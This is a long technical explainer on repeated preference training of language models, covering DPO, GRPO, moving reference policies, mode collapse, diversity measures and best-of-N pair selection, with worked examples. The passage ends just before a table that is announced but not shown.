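# Repeated Preference Training of Language Models: Why It Narrows Outputs and When Replaying Past Examples Helps

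## Preference training that repeats, and what narrowing means

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then usually learns from written demonstrations of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes after these stages. A person or a program marks one answer to a prompt as better than another, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Developers use comparisons partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The comparisons may come from a fixed dataset or from repeated rounds in which the model writes the answers it then learns from.

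Repeated rounds of preference training usually produce higher scores than training on a single fixed dataset. They can also cause the model to give one kind of answer where it used to give several, and to lose skills that the comparisons never exercised. One family of remedies is replay, a long-standing machine learning technique in which the developer stores past examples and trains on them again. Much of the evidence about replay in language models comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. It is less certain how far that evidence applies to preference training.

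### Policy, judge, reference policy and the DPO loss

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected by a *judge*. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before preference training starts. Training discourages the policy from moving far from this copy.

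Preference training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score and the gap between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

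Earlier systems fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score, minus a penalty. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy's answers varied instead of letting them narrow to a single high-scoring one.

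Their own method, DPO, does without the separate reward model. The policy that best solves the penalised problem has a known form: the reference probability of each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Read backwards, this means that the ratio between policy and reference already encodes a score. Putting that score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each preference pair:

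loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed an answer's probability since the reference was frozen. It is zero if the probability has not changed, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen. The loss subtracts the rejected answer's logarithm from the chosen answer's, and it falls as this difference grows.

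Before the first update, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to about 0.63. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen answer lost half its probability and the rejected answer lost seven eighths, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms.

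Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. They found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The coefficient β controls how much a preference can change the policy. In the ideal solution, a one-point score advantage multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

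### One round, and how often the generator changes

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a loop. A copy of the model, the generator, wrote several answers to each prompt. For ordinary chat requests, a reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. A training step then used the DPO loss to update the model being trained, the policy, on a batch of these pairs. The system later copied the policy's new weights into the generator, so the next answers came from the changed model. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and the team paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The training step skipped any problem whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, because they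 couldn't form a pair.

The common training regimes lie on one scale, the number of updates between replacements of the generator, which Lanchantin and colleagues write as s.

| Regime | Updates between replacements (s) | Source of the answers in the current batch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | no replacement | the starting model, or some other model |
| Iterative | about one full pass over the prompts | the policy as it stood when the round began |
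| Semi-online | a few, up to perhaps a hundred | the policy as it stood at most s − 1 updates ago |
| Online | 1 | the current policy |

The boundaries between these categories are loose, and some writers count iterative training as semi-online. The same s also covers a different number of passes through the data depending on the size of the dataset. In the chat experiments, which used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, one pass took about 32 updates. Setting s = 100 would have meant about three passes between replacements, and the team found that too unstable to use. The mathematics dataset was so large that one pass would have taken about 4,000 updates, and s = 100 worked well there. The last column of the table describes *staleness*, the number of updates between the policy that produced an example and the policy now learning from it. Staleness is zero in online training and grows until the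 end of the run in offline training.

Online AI feedback (Guo and colleagues, 2024) was an early fully online method. At each training step, the current policy generates two answers and a separate language model picks the better one, so training doesn't have to wait for human labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists it among several ways to avoid that wait. In other versions, a reward model labels the pairs, the policy grades its own answers, or human-written answers serve as the chosen ones and the policy's own as the rejected. The main argument for stopping short of fully online training is speed. One of the surveyed methods is based on the observation that generation takes about 70% of training time, and with a larger s, many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for the next update.

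### Whether the reference policy moves too

The generator can change while the reference policy stays the same. The generator produces the answers to be compared, while the loss measures change relative to the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the two choices separate parameters in its theory of repeated training.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model during offline training, keeping the preference data fixed. A soft update blends a fraction α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, while a hard update copies the policy over the reference every τ steps. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the best results came with α around 0.5 to 0.6, or with τ at 512. Lanchantin and colleagues did the opposite in their chat experiments,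 keeping the reference fixed while replacing the generator as often as every training update. In their mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online DPO runs replaced both the generator and the reference.

β limits the policy's total distance from the starting model only if the reference model stays fixed. If the reference is periodically replaced with the current policy, β limits only the distance moved since the last replacement, so a long run can end far from the starting model through many small steps. Comparisons between "offline" and "online" training can therefore also include a difference in how the reference was handled, unless the experimenters state what they did with it.

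### Training with a checker in place of a judge

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The most common method is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to each question. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, and each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Updates then raise the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with positive advantage and lower it in the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set range in one round of updates, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference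 model. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy.

GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needed an additional network to estimate how well an answer was likely to score. GRPO saves memory by comparing each answer with others in its group instead, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often needs far more samples per prompt. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 answers to each question and made one update after each round of sampling, so their method is at the online end of the scale. They also tried an iterative version that resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round. This version also keeps retraining the reward model on new data mixed with 10% of older data, which is a small use of replay.

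Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shares a loop with preference training. In both, the policy writes answers, something scores them, and the update changes which answers the policy will write next. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop can narrow a policy. The checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve rare ones. But an update can only reinforce answers the policy has sampled, so a kind of answer that is slightly more common early on gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still.

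Unlike the checker in RLVR, a preference judge ranks correct answers against each other, and it may always favour the same style. RLVR therefore gives a fairly clean view of what self-sampling does when the scorer rates all correct answers equally. We can't tell from RLVR how much a judge's bias would add, and the size of an effect measured there may differ in chat.

### Three events that share the name "collapse"

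*Collapse* can mean narrowing, a fall in the variety of answers that the policy gives. d'Aliberti and colleagues show this with a puzzle that asks for the points of a graph to be coloured so that no two connected points match. In an example with six valid colourings, training made the policy more accurate, but nearly all its correct answers came to use the same colouring. Each valid colouring is a *solution mode*, one kind of acceptable answer regardless of wording. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, distinguish the loss of modes from two harmless changes that resemble it. The policy may shift probability from wrong answers to right ones, or it may settle on standard wording for each method without losing any method. They reserve the term "correct-solution mode collapse" for cases where probability concentrates on substantially fewer distinct and valid strategies.

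Forgetting is the loss of an ability or behaviour that the model had earlier. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their Llama model on chat requests alone, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics had raised the original model's accuracy to 58.7%, but when they took a checkpoint trained this way and continued on chat requests, it ended at 33.3%, below the original 47.4%. Chat scores rose substantially in both runs. A model trained on both kinds of prompt together reached 57.3%, so chat training did not have to reduce accuracy in mathematics. Xiao and colleagues use the established term *alignment tax* for such losses.

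A third problem is that training can fail suddenly. In one of the RLVR runs of Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped marking a final answer in the required format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of such runs, describes a failure after about 80 stable steps and attributes it to a learning rate held at its peak for too long. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO was also prone to sudden divergence, and stabilised it by changing a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that applies the updates. These failures have their own engineering fixes, whereas replay mainly addresses narrowing and forgetting.

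Extreme narrowing can make a training run fail. *What Broke & Why* also describes runs in which all the answers in a group become identical within 20 to 50 steps. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so the learning signal under GRPO disappears. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses "collapse" in yet another sense. Its "alignment collapse" happens when developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs. The policy exploits errors in the reward model, and the resulting feedback strengthens those errors.

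### How researchers measure variety

*Token entropy* takes the least compute of the measures, and most training systems log it. At each position in an answer, the policy assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy at that position is −Σ p log p, and the measure is its average over many positions. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, a 90/10 split gives 0.33, and certainty gives 0. The measure needs fresh samples because the stored answers in an offline run came from an older model, so entropy measured along them can miss a change in what the policy would write.

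Token entropy is also a poor guide to the loss of solution modes, because it averages over everything the policy writes. Yu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions across six RLVR methods and two model sizes. Incorrect answers had higher token entropy in all 12 cases, and the difference was clear in 10. Entropy will therefore tend to fall as a policy makes fewer mistakes, even if it loses no solution modes. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the smaller model trained with it still solved 61% of the MATH500 problems and the larger model solved 71%.

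*Embedding distance* compares the meanings of whole answers. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine distance between these lists is averaged over pairs of answers to the same prompt. An average of zero means that all the answers have the same meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied this measure to 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, with 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The average fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for the two fully trained versions. The Vendi score, which converts the similarities between the same answers into an effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

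Counting different words can give the opposite result. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for one of those fully trained versions, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the stories became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues also repeated the embedding measurement on correct answers only, to see how much of the lost variety had consisted of mistakes. On a test of checkable formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, compared with 38% on a set of short Python exercises. Most of the apparent narrowing on the Python exercises therefore came from removing errors, so raw comparisons can overstate the loss of variety among correct answers.

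*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question it equals 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the chance that one sample is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies that treat a fall in pass@k as a loss of diversity. This inference is reasonable, since a policy that has settled on one wrong approach to a hard problem gains little from more attempts. But a steady or rising pass@k does not show that the outputs are still varied, because the formula does not account for how the correct answers differ.

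*Pairwise correct-mode diversity*, which d'Aliberti and colleagues introduced with a benchmark of many-answer puzzles, isolates that difference. It is the probability that two correct answers, drawn at random, belong to different solution modes. If q is each mode's share of the correct answers, this probability is 1 − Σq². Two modes with equal shares give 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. A single mode gives 0, and an even spread over m modes gives 1 − 1/m.

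Suppose a question has two valid solution modes. Before training, 10% of the policy's answers are correct, split evenly between the modes. After training, 90% are correct, and those correct answers are split 90/10. Pass@8 rises from 0.57 to almost exactly 1. The expected number of different correct modes among eight samples also rises, from 0.67 to 1.53, because the policy produces more correct answers. But pairwise correct-mode diversity, the probability that two correct answers use different modes, falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

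Yu and colleagues observed a milder version in practice. They measure variety by the effective number of modes, the exponential of the entropy of the shares, which is 2 for a 50/50 split and about 1.4 for 90/10. After a single GRPO training run, their 3-billion-parameter model had kept 94.2% of its effective modes, a small loss that was not visible in pass@64, which rose from 92.8% to 93.0%.

Pairwise correct-mode diversity is undefined when the policy produces no correct answers and unreliable when it produces only a few. It also requires a way to decide whether two answers are the same solution. A program can do this for graph colourings, but there is no agreed list of the distinct good replies to a request for advice or a short story. Studies of preference training on open-ended prompts therefore have to rely on cruder measures, such as embedding distance, or on another model to classify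 which answers differ.

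## How a moving reference and self-generated samples concentrate the policy

Two causes of narrowing arise only when training repeats. If developers replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, small differences in reward add up. The policy also generates the answers it learns from, so common answers get more training than rare ones, even when a judge or checker rates them equally. Most of the evidence for both causes is mathematical. The supporting experiments use toy problems, RLVR and image generators, and none tests iterative preference training directly.

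### The target of a single round

The ideal policy from which DPO derives its loss is also the optimum for other training with the same KL penalty. For one prompt, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward (in DPO, its hidden score) and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. With β at 0.5, the exponential factors are e² (7.39), e^1.8 (6.05) and 1. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 3.69, 1.81 and 0.20, and dividing by the total of 5.71 gives new probabilities of about 65%, 32% and 3.5%. The bad answer has nearly disappeared. Both good answers remain likely, but the ratio between them has risen from 5:3 to about 2:1.

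If the reference stays fixed, further rounds can bring an imperfectly trained policy closer to this target, but the target is still 65%, 32% and 3.5% after ten rounds.

### Replacing the reference divides β by the number of rounds

Now suppose that each round starts by copying the current policy over the reference. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), where π₀ is the starting policy and ∝ means "proportional to". The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so

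π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

The constants that rescale the probabilities are the same for every answer, so they drop out. After T rounds,

π_T ∝ π₀ · exp(T·r/β) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/T) )

This is exactly the optimum of a single round with β divided by T. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same path for reinforcement learning when each round is solved exactly. The result also holds for iterative DPO if the judge stays the same and each round recovers the judge's scores exactly.

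For the three answers above, the moving reference gives these results:

| Rounds | Equivalent β in one round | First answer (reward 1.0) | Second answer (reward 0.9) | Third answer (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 32% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 71% | 29% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 92% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.025 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% |

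After ten rounds, the policy gives the first answer about 92% of the time, although that answer's reward is only 0.1 higher than the second's. The average reward rises from 0.77 to 0.93 in the first round and by only 0.06 over the next nine. Pairwise correct-mode diversity, counting both good answers as correct, falls only from 0.47 to 0.44 in the first round, but drops to 0.14 by the tenth.

In the example, each round multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 1.22. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the factor would be 2.7, and ten rounds would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

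If the rewards of the two good answers were swapped, so that the rarer one was slightly better, the two would become close to equally likely after two or three rounds. But the originally rarer answer would keep gaining probability, reaching about 82% by the tenth round. A moving reference can therefore increase variety for a while, but any balance between unequally rewarded answers is temporary.

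The training target can move even without an explicit reference or a KL penalty. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed plain policy-gradient training, on which GRPO builds, and showed that each update initially moves the policy towards a target made by multiplying the old policy by exp(advantage) and rescaling. The next update starts from the new policy, so its target is different. The paper's experiments used image generators, and pictures for the same prompt became more alike during training.

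In the DPO experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, only the online and semi-online mathematics runs moved the reference, so only those runs could accumulate reward differences as the table shows. Any narrowing in the chat runs would have to come from another cause.

### Why equally good answers also separate

With exact optimisation, every round multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays what it was in the starting policy. But d'Aliberti and colleagues saw a policy settle on one of six valid graph colourings, even though the checker rewarded all six equally. Explaining this requires looking at the individual updates that move a policy towards the optimum.

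The simplest model is a *softmax policy*, which gives each answer i an adjustable score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). The average reward is r̄ = Σ p_j r_j. Its gradient with respect to z_i, which determines how far an update pushes that score, is

p_i · (r_i − r̄)

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation), so the expected push is the answer's probability times its advantage. The probability is a factor because the policy must sample an answer before an update can reinforce it.

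Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The update pushes on each answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows, and if the advantage stays the same, the difference in push is larger at the next update.

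If training follows these expected pushes in very small steps, the odds of A over B rise from 3 to 1 at the start to about 8 to 1 at 90% accuracy and about 24 to 1 at 99%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales all the pushes for a prompt equally. This changes how quickly the policy reaches a given accuracy, but not the odds at that accuracy.

The calculation carries over to a simple form of preference training. Suppose the current policy writes two answers, the judge marks the better one as chosen, and every pair counts equally. The expected push on an answer is then its probability times the difference between its win rate and its loss rate against the policy's other answers. If the judge has no preference between A and B but always prefers them to the wrong answer, the pushes on A and B are again in a ratio of 3 to 1. DPO weights all pairs equally only at the start of a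 round, and only if the reference equals the policy at that point. Later in the round, it gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well. Selecting only the best and worst of many answers also changes the calculation.

A KL penalty with a fixed reference opposes this drift. When the odds of A over B rise above the reference's 3 to 1, the penalty is larger for A than for B, and at the exact optimum the odds would return to 3 to 1. The penalty opposes drift much less if the reference moves during training. If the odds have reached 8 to 1 when the developer replaces the reference with the current policy, the penalty then pulls towards 8 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The reset stops the penalty from reversing any separation that sampling has already caused between equally rewarded answers, though it doesn't cause that separation.

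### How rare answers drop out of the samples

The expected update is an average over many possible batches, but a single batch is small and can miss rare answers. If a correct answer has probability 0.02 and the policy samples eight answers to the prompt, the chance that none of them is that answer is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In those batches the answer receives no direct reinforcement, while the correct answers that were sampled gain probability relative to it. If its probability falls to 0.005, the chance of missing it rises to about 96%.

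In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) describe this as a sampling threshold. With K samples per prompt, an answer whose probability is far below 1/K almost never appears, and they conclude that it can't recover. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the answer still has a nonzero probability and may eventually be sampled. With eight samples, an answer with probability 0.02 appears on average once in about seven visits to the prompt. But one pass through the mathematics prompts of Lanchantin and colleagues took about 4,000 updates, so at that rate a rare method for solving a particular problem would go unreinforced for tens of thousands of updates.

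Larger groups delay the loss of rare answers. DeepSeekMath uses 64 samples per question, so an answer with probability 0.02 is missing from only 27% of groups.

A missed correct answer's own probability doesn't always fall, although Lochab and colleagues argue that it must because the rising scores of sampled answers take probability away from it. The update also lowers the scores of sampled wrong answers, which frees probability for everything else. Early in training, when the policy makes many mistakes, a missed correct answer can gain probability even as it becomes less likely relative to the more common correct answers. Once most sampled answers are correct, there is little probability left to free, and the missed answer's probability usually falls.

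Offline training has no comparable feedback, because its dataset doesn't change with the policy. A rare answer in the dataset appears in every pass, no matter how unlikely the policy has become to generate it. A replay buffer could restore some of this protection by keeping answers that the current policy would rarely sample.

### The winner-takes-all results

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the feedback loop. They assume a softmax policy that chooses one outcome and receives a reward for it, and training that follows the exact gradient of average reward in infinitely small steps. Their theorem gives the rate at which the log-odds between two outcomes change:

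d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here a_i is the advantage of outcome i. If i and j have equal positive advantages, the more probable one increases its lead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the policy inevitably collapses onto one outcome, and that better exploration can only delay this.

The equation is correct, but "inevitably" holds only in the limit of endless training. When all correct answers earn the same reward, their advantage shrinks as the policy makes fewer mistakes. In the example with answers A and B, each further increase in the odds of A over B therefore requires the error rate to fall again. A run that stops at 90% accuracy leaves odds of about 8 to 1, so the policy has narrowed substantially but still produces B. The equation also changes when training includes a KL penalty, which adds a term that can cancel the drift.

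Lochab and colleagues obtained a similar result for GRPO with a finite number of samples. For two correct answers, the expected change in their log-odds at one update is

η · A⁺ · K · (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage that all correct answers share, and K the number of samples. They assume no KL penalty, and they treat all solutions that use the same strategy as a single answer. They also proved that once every answer is correct, the objective is indifferent to how the policy divides its probability among them. A policy that always gives one solution and a policy that spreads evenly over twenty both have the maximum score. The final division therefore depends on how training happened to reach full accuracy.

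Which mode wins can also depend on luck. Even if two correct modes start with equal probability, eight correct samples split four and four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one mode gets more reinforcement, and the loop amplifies the difference. In a simulation with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that a policy that started with equal probabilities collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them.

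They compare this to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour. The comparison is useful but understates the effect. In the classic urn, early luck persists, but the expected share of each colour never changes, and the urn usually settles on a mixture. The softmax update preserves early luck and also favours whichever answer is already ahead.

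Sinha and colleagues tested the loop on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training, but nearly all its samples ended at the destination with more paths, despite a bonus for keeping the policy random. When the team divided each reward by how often its destination appeared in the group, both destinations kept similar shares. This supports their explanation, because removing the effect of probability removed the collapse. The result suggests that a solution mode with many possible wordings could have an early advantage in a language model, even if the checker scores it no higher than the alternatives.

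The probability factor can also suppress the best answer, at least temporarily. Huang and colleagues constructed a one-prompt problem in which the starting policy gives the optimal answer at least one time in six, and trained a policy on it with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. The average reward rose throughout the first phase, while the probability of the optimal answer became exponentially small. The policy eventually recovered, so this kind of collapse is reversible when the rewards differ, but the number of steps needed grew exponentially as they required a better final policy.

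Their remedy is to move the reference. A strong penalty for departing from the latest policy keeps each round short and easy to solve, and the improvements add up over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round is solved accurately enough, then for most prompts the policy's chance of giving an optimal answer never falls below half the starting model's. They note that ProRL, an RLVR training recipe, resets the reference because the penalty for departing from a fixed one had come to dominate the loss and slow the updates.

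This benefit is consistent with the table above, because moving the reference can keep the best answer likely and still reduce the variety of the policy's good answers. Huang and colleagues measure the total probability of all optimal answers. In the table, only the first answer is optimal. Its probability rises from 50% to 92%, while that of the almost equally good second answer falls from 30% to 8%.

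### The argument that the objective is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a policy can become narrow without repeated rounds or unlucky samples, because the optimum of a single round is often narrow already. Under the formula for that optimum, the log-odds between two answers are

log[ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

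When β is small, the reward term dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A hundred rounds with a moving reference and β at 0.1 would have the same optimal policy.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for whole strategies. If the best strategy starts with half the probability and beats every other by a margin Δ, the optimal policy gives it at least 99% of the probability once Δ/β reaches 4.6. With a margin of 0.1 and β at 0.5, training with a moving reference would reach that point after 23 rounds.

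Under the formula, every answer that has some probability under the reference keeps some at the optimum, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But the remaining probability may be too small to matter. After ten rounds in the table, the third answer has a probability of a little under one in a billion, and no realistic number of samples would include it.

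When two answers have equal rewards, the reward term is zero, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's odds between them whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a policy diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, and an answer that is rare under the reference stays rare relative to others with the same reward. But if narrowing means a fall in variety, this optimum hasn't narrowed the correct answers, so for equal rewards their case is weaker than their title suggests. A policy that becomes less varied among equally rewarded answers must have departed from this optimum, and the sampling loop is one way this can happen.

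Another explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the standard "reverse" form, which averages over the policy's own answers and so penalises the policy little for ignoring regions it never samples. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a sufficiently flexible policy would reproduce all of the target's modes and that this form favours a single mode only when the policy is too inflexible to match the target.

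*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on tiny, inflexible models that chose each token based only on the previous one. With β at 0.02, training raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6% but left the models far from the ideal target, which would have kept the base model's relative preferences among valid outputs. Their average distance from the target was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, although other models of the same kind could get within 0.36. Language models are far more flexible, so the size of this effect doesn't transfer, but a short training run on a small set of adjustable weights may still fall well short of the ideal.

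### Where the derivations depart from real training

The rule that T rounds divide β by T assumes that training solves every round exactly. In practice, training usually stops each round earlier, so ten rounds may concentrate the policy less than the table indicates. Huang and colleagues allow for small errors, but for ten rounds and a starting model that gives the best answer half the time, their guarantee requires each round to end within a KL divergence of about 0.00002 from its exact optimum.

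The softmax calculations treat each prompt separately and give each answer its own score, but in a language model all prompts share the same weights. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with a single letter, and was rewarded for agreement among its own samples instead of correctness. The model mostly came to give the same letter for all the questions. Narrowing on one prompt can therefore spread to others, including prompts on which the policy had shown no preference.

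Sharing weights can also help a rare answer. If a method appears too rarely on one problem to be reinforced there, its success on similar problems may still keep it in use. The theorems of Sinha and colleagues and of Lochab and colleagues can't be used to determine which effect is stronger, because they give each outcome or strategy a single score. In effect, this assumes that reinforcing one wording of a method strengthens every other wording equally and has no effect on other methods.

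Finally, the derivations assume that the rewards stay fixed. If the reward model changes between rounds and the reference moves, the final policy is proportional to π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / β ), where r₁ to r_T are the rewards used in successive rounds. Random scoring errors that differ between rounds partly cancel in this sum, but an error that a fixed judge repeats in every round grows in proportion to T, as a real difference in quality does.

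## How pair selection, rejected answers and a fixed judge add to the narrowing

Preference training usually discards most of the answers the policy samples. It also lowers the probability of rejected answers, which can change the probability of answers that nobody compared. Finally, it relies on a judge with biases. Each of these can narrow a policy in a single round, and repetition usually strengthens the effect. The experiments on rejected answers use DPO, mostly with pairs collected once. The longest experiments on repeated selection fine-tune models only on the winning outputs, so their results only partly apply to DPO.

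### Training on the best and worst of N samples

When only the best and worst of N sampled answers form the preference pair, as in the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the other N − 2 have no effect on the update.

Let F be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's frequency by N · F^(N−1) among the chosen answers and by N · (1 − F)^(N−1) among the rejected ones. The first expression is the single-winner case of a formula that *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derived for robots whose users pick the best few of N attempts.

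Suppose half of a policy's answers are in style A and half in style B. Scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 for A answers and between 0 and 1 for B answers, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

| N | Chosen answers that come from the middle half of all scores | Style B among chosen answers | Style B among rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 8 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
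| 64 | about 0.000001% | 2% | 98% |

Style A's small average advantage barely matters with two samples, but with 64, almost every pair trains the policy to prefer A to B, even though many B answers score higher than many A answers.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a formula that shows how N interacts with β. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to π_ref · (π_w / π_l)^(1/β). Substituting the best-of-N and worst-of-N frequencies gives

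π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( F / (1 − F) )^((N−1)/β)

Under this approximation, going from two samples to eight has the same effect as dividing β by seven. The real effect can be larger, because the best and worst answers in a group are not independent. The best always outscores the worst, so no pair contradicts the reward model's ranking, and training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the two answers further apart. The separation is then limited by the amount of training, not by β alone.

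This selection also discards the size of the score gap. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a slightly better answer wins only slightly more than half the time, but here it wins every time. As the policy's samples become more alike, the gap between best and worst shrinks, yet a new pair still starts with full weight if the reference has just moved to the current policy. The ranking of near-equal answers then depends increasingly on the reward model's noise and biases. The two answers' contributions cancel completely only when the answers are identical.

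In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved the results, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. They also cite Khaki and colleagues, who found that pairing the best answer with a random one performed about as well as pairing it with the worst. Developers may therefore be able to avoid using the worst answer with little loss in performance. However, these comparisons measured only performance, so they don't show how much variety the policy would keep.

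### The squeezing effect

A language model applies a softmax to its scores for the next token. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability reduces that token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of the others gets the largest increase. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

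The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1, for four possible tokens.

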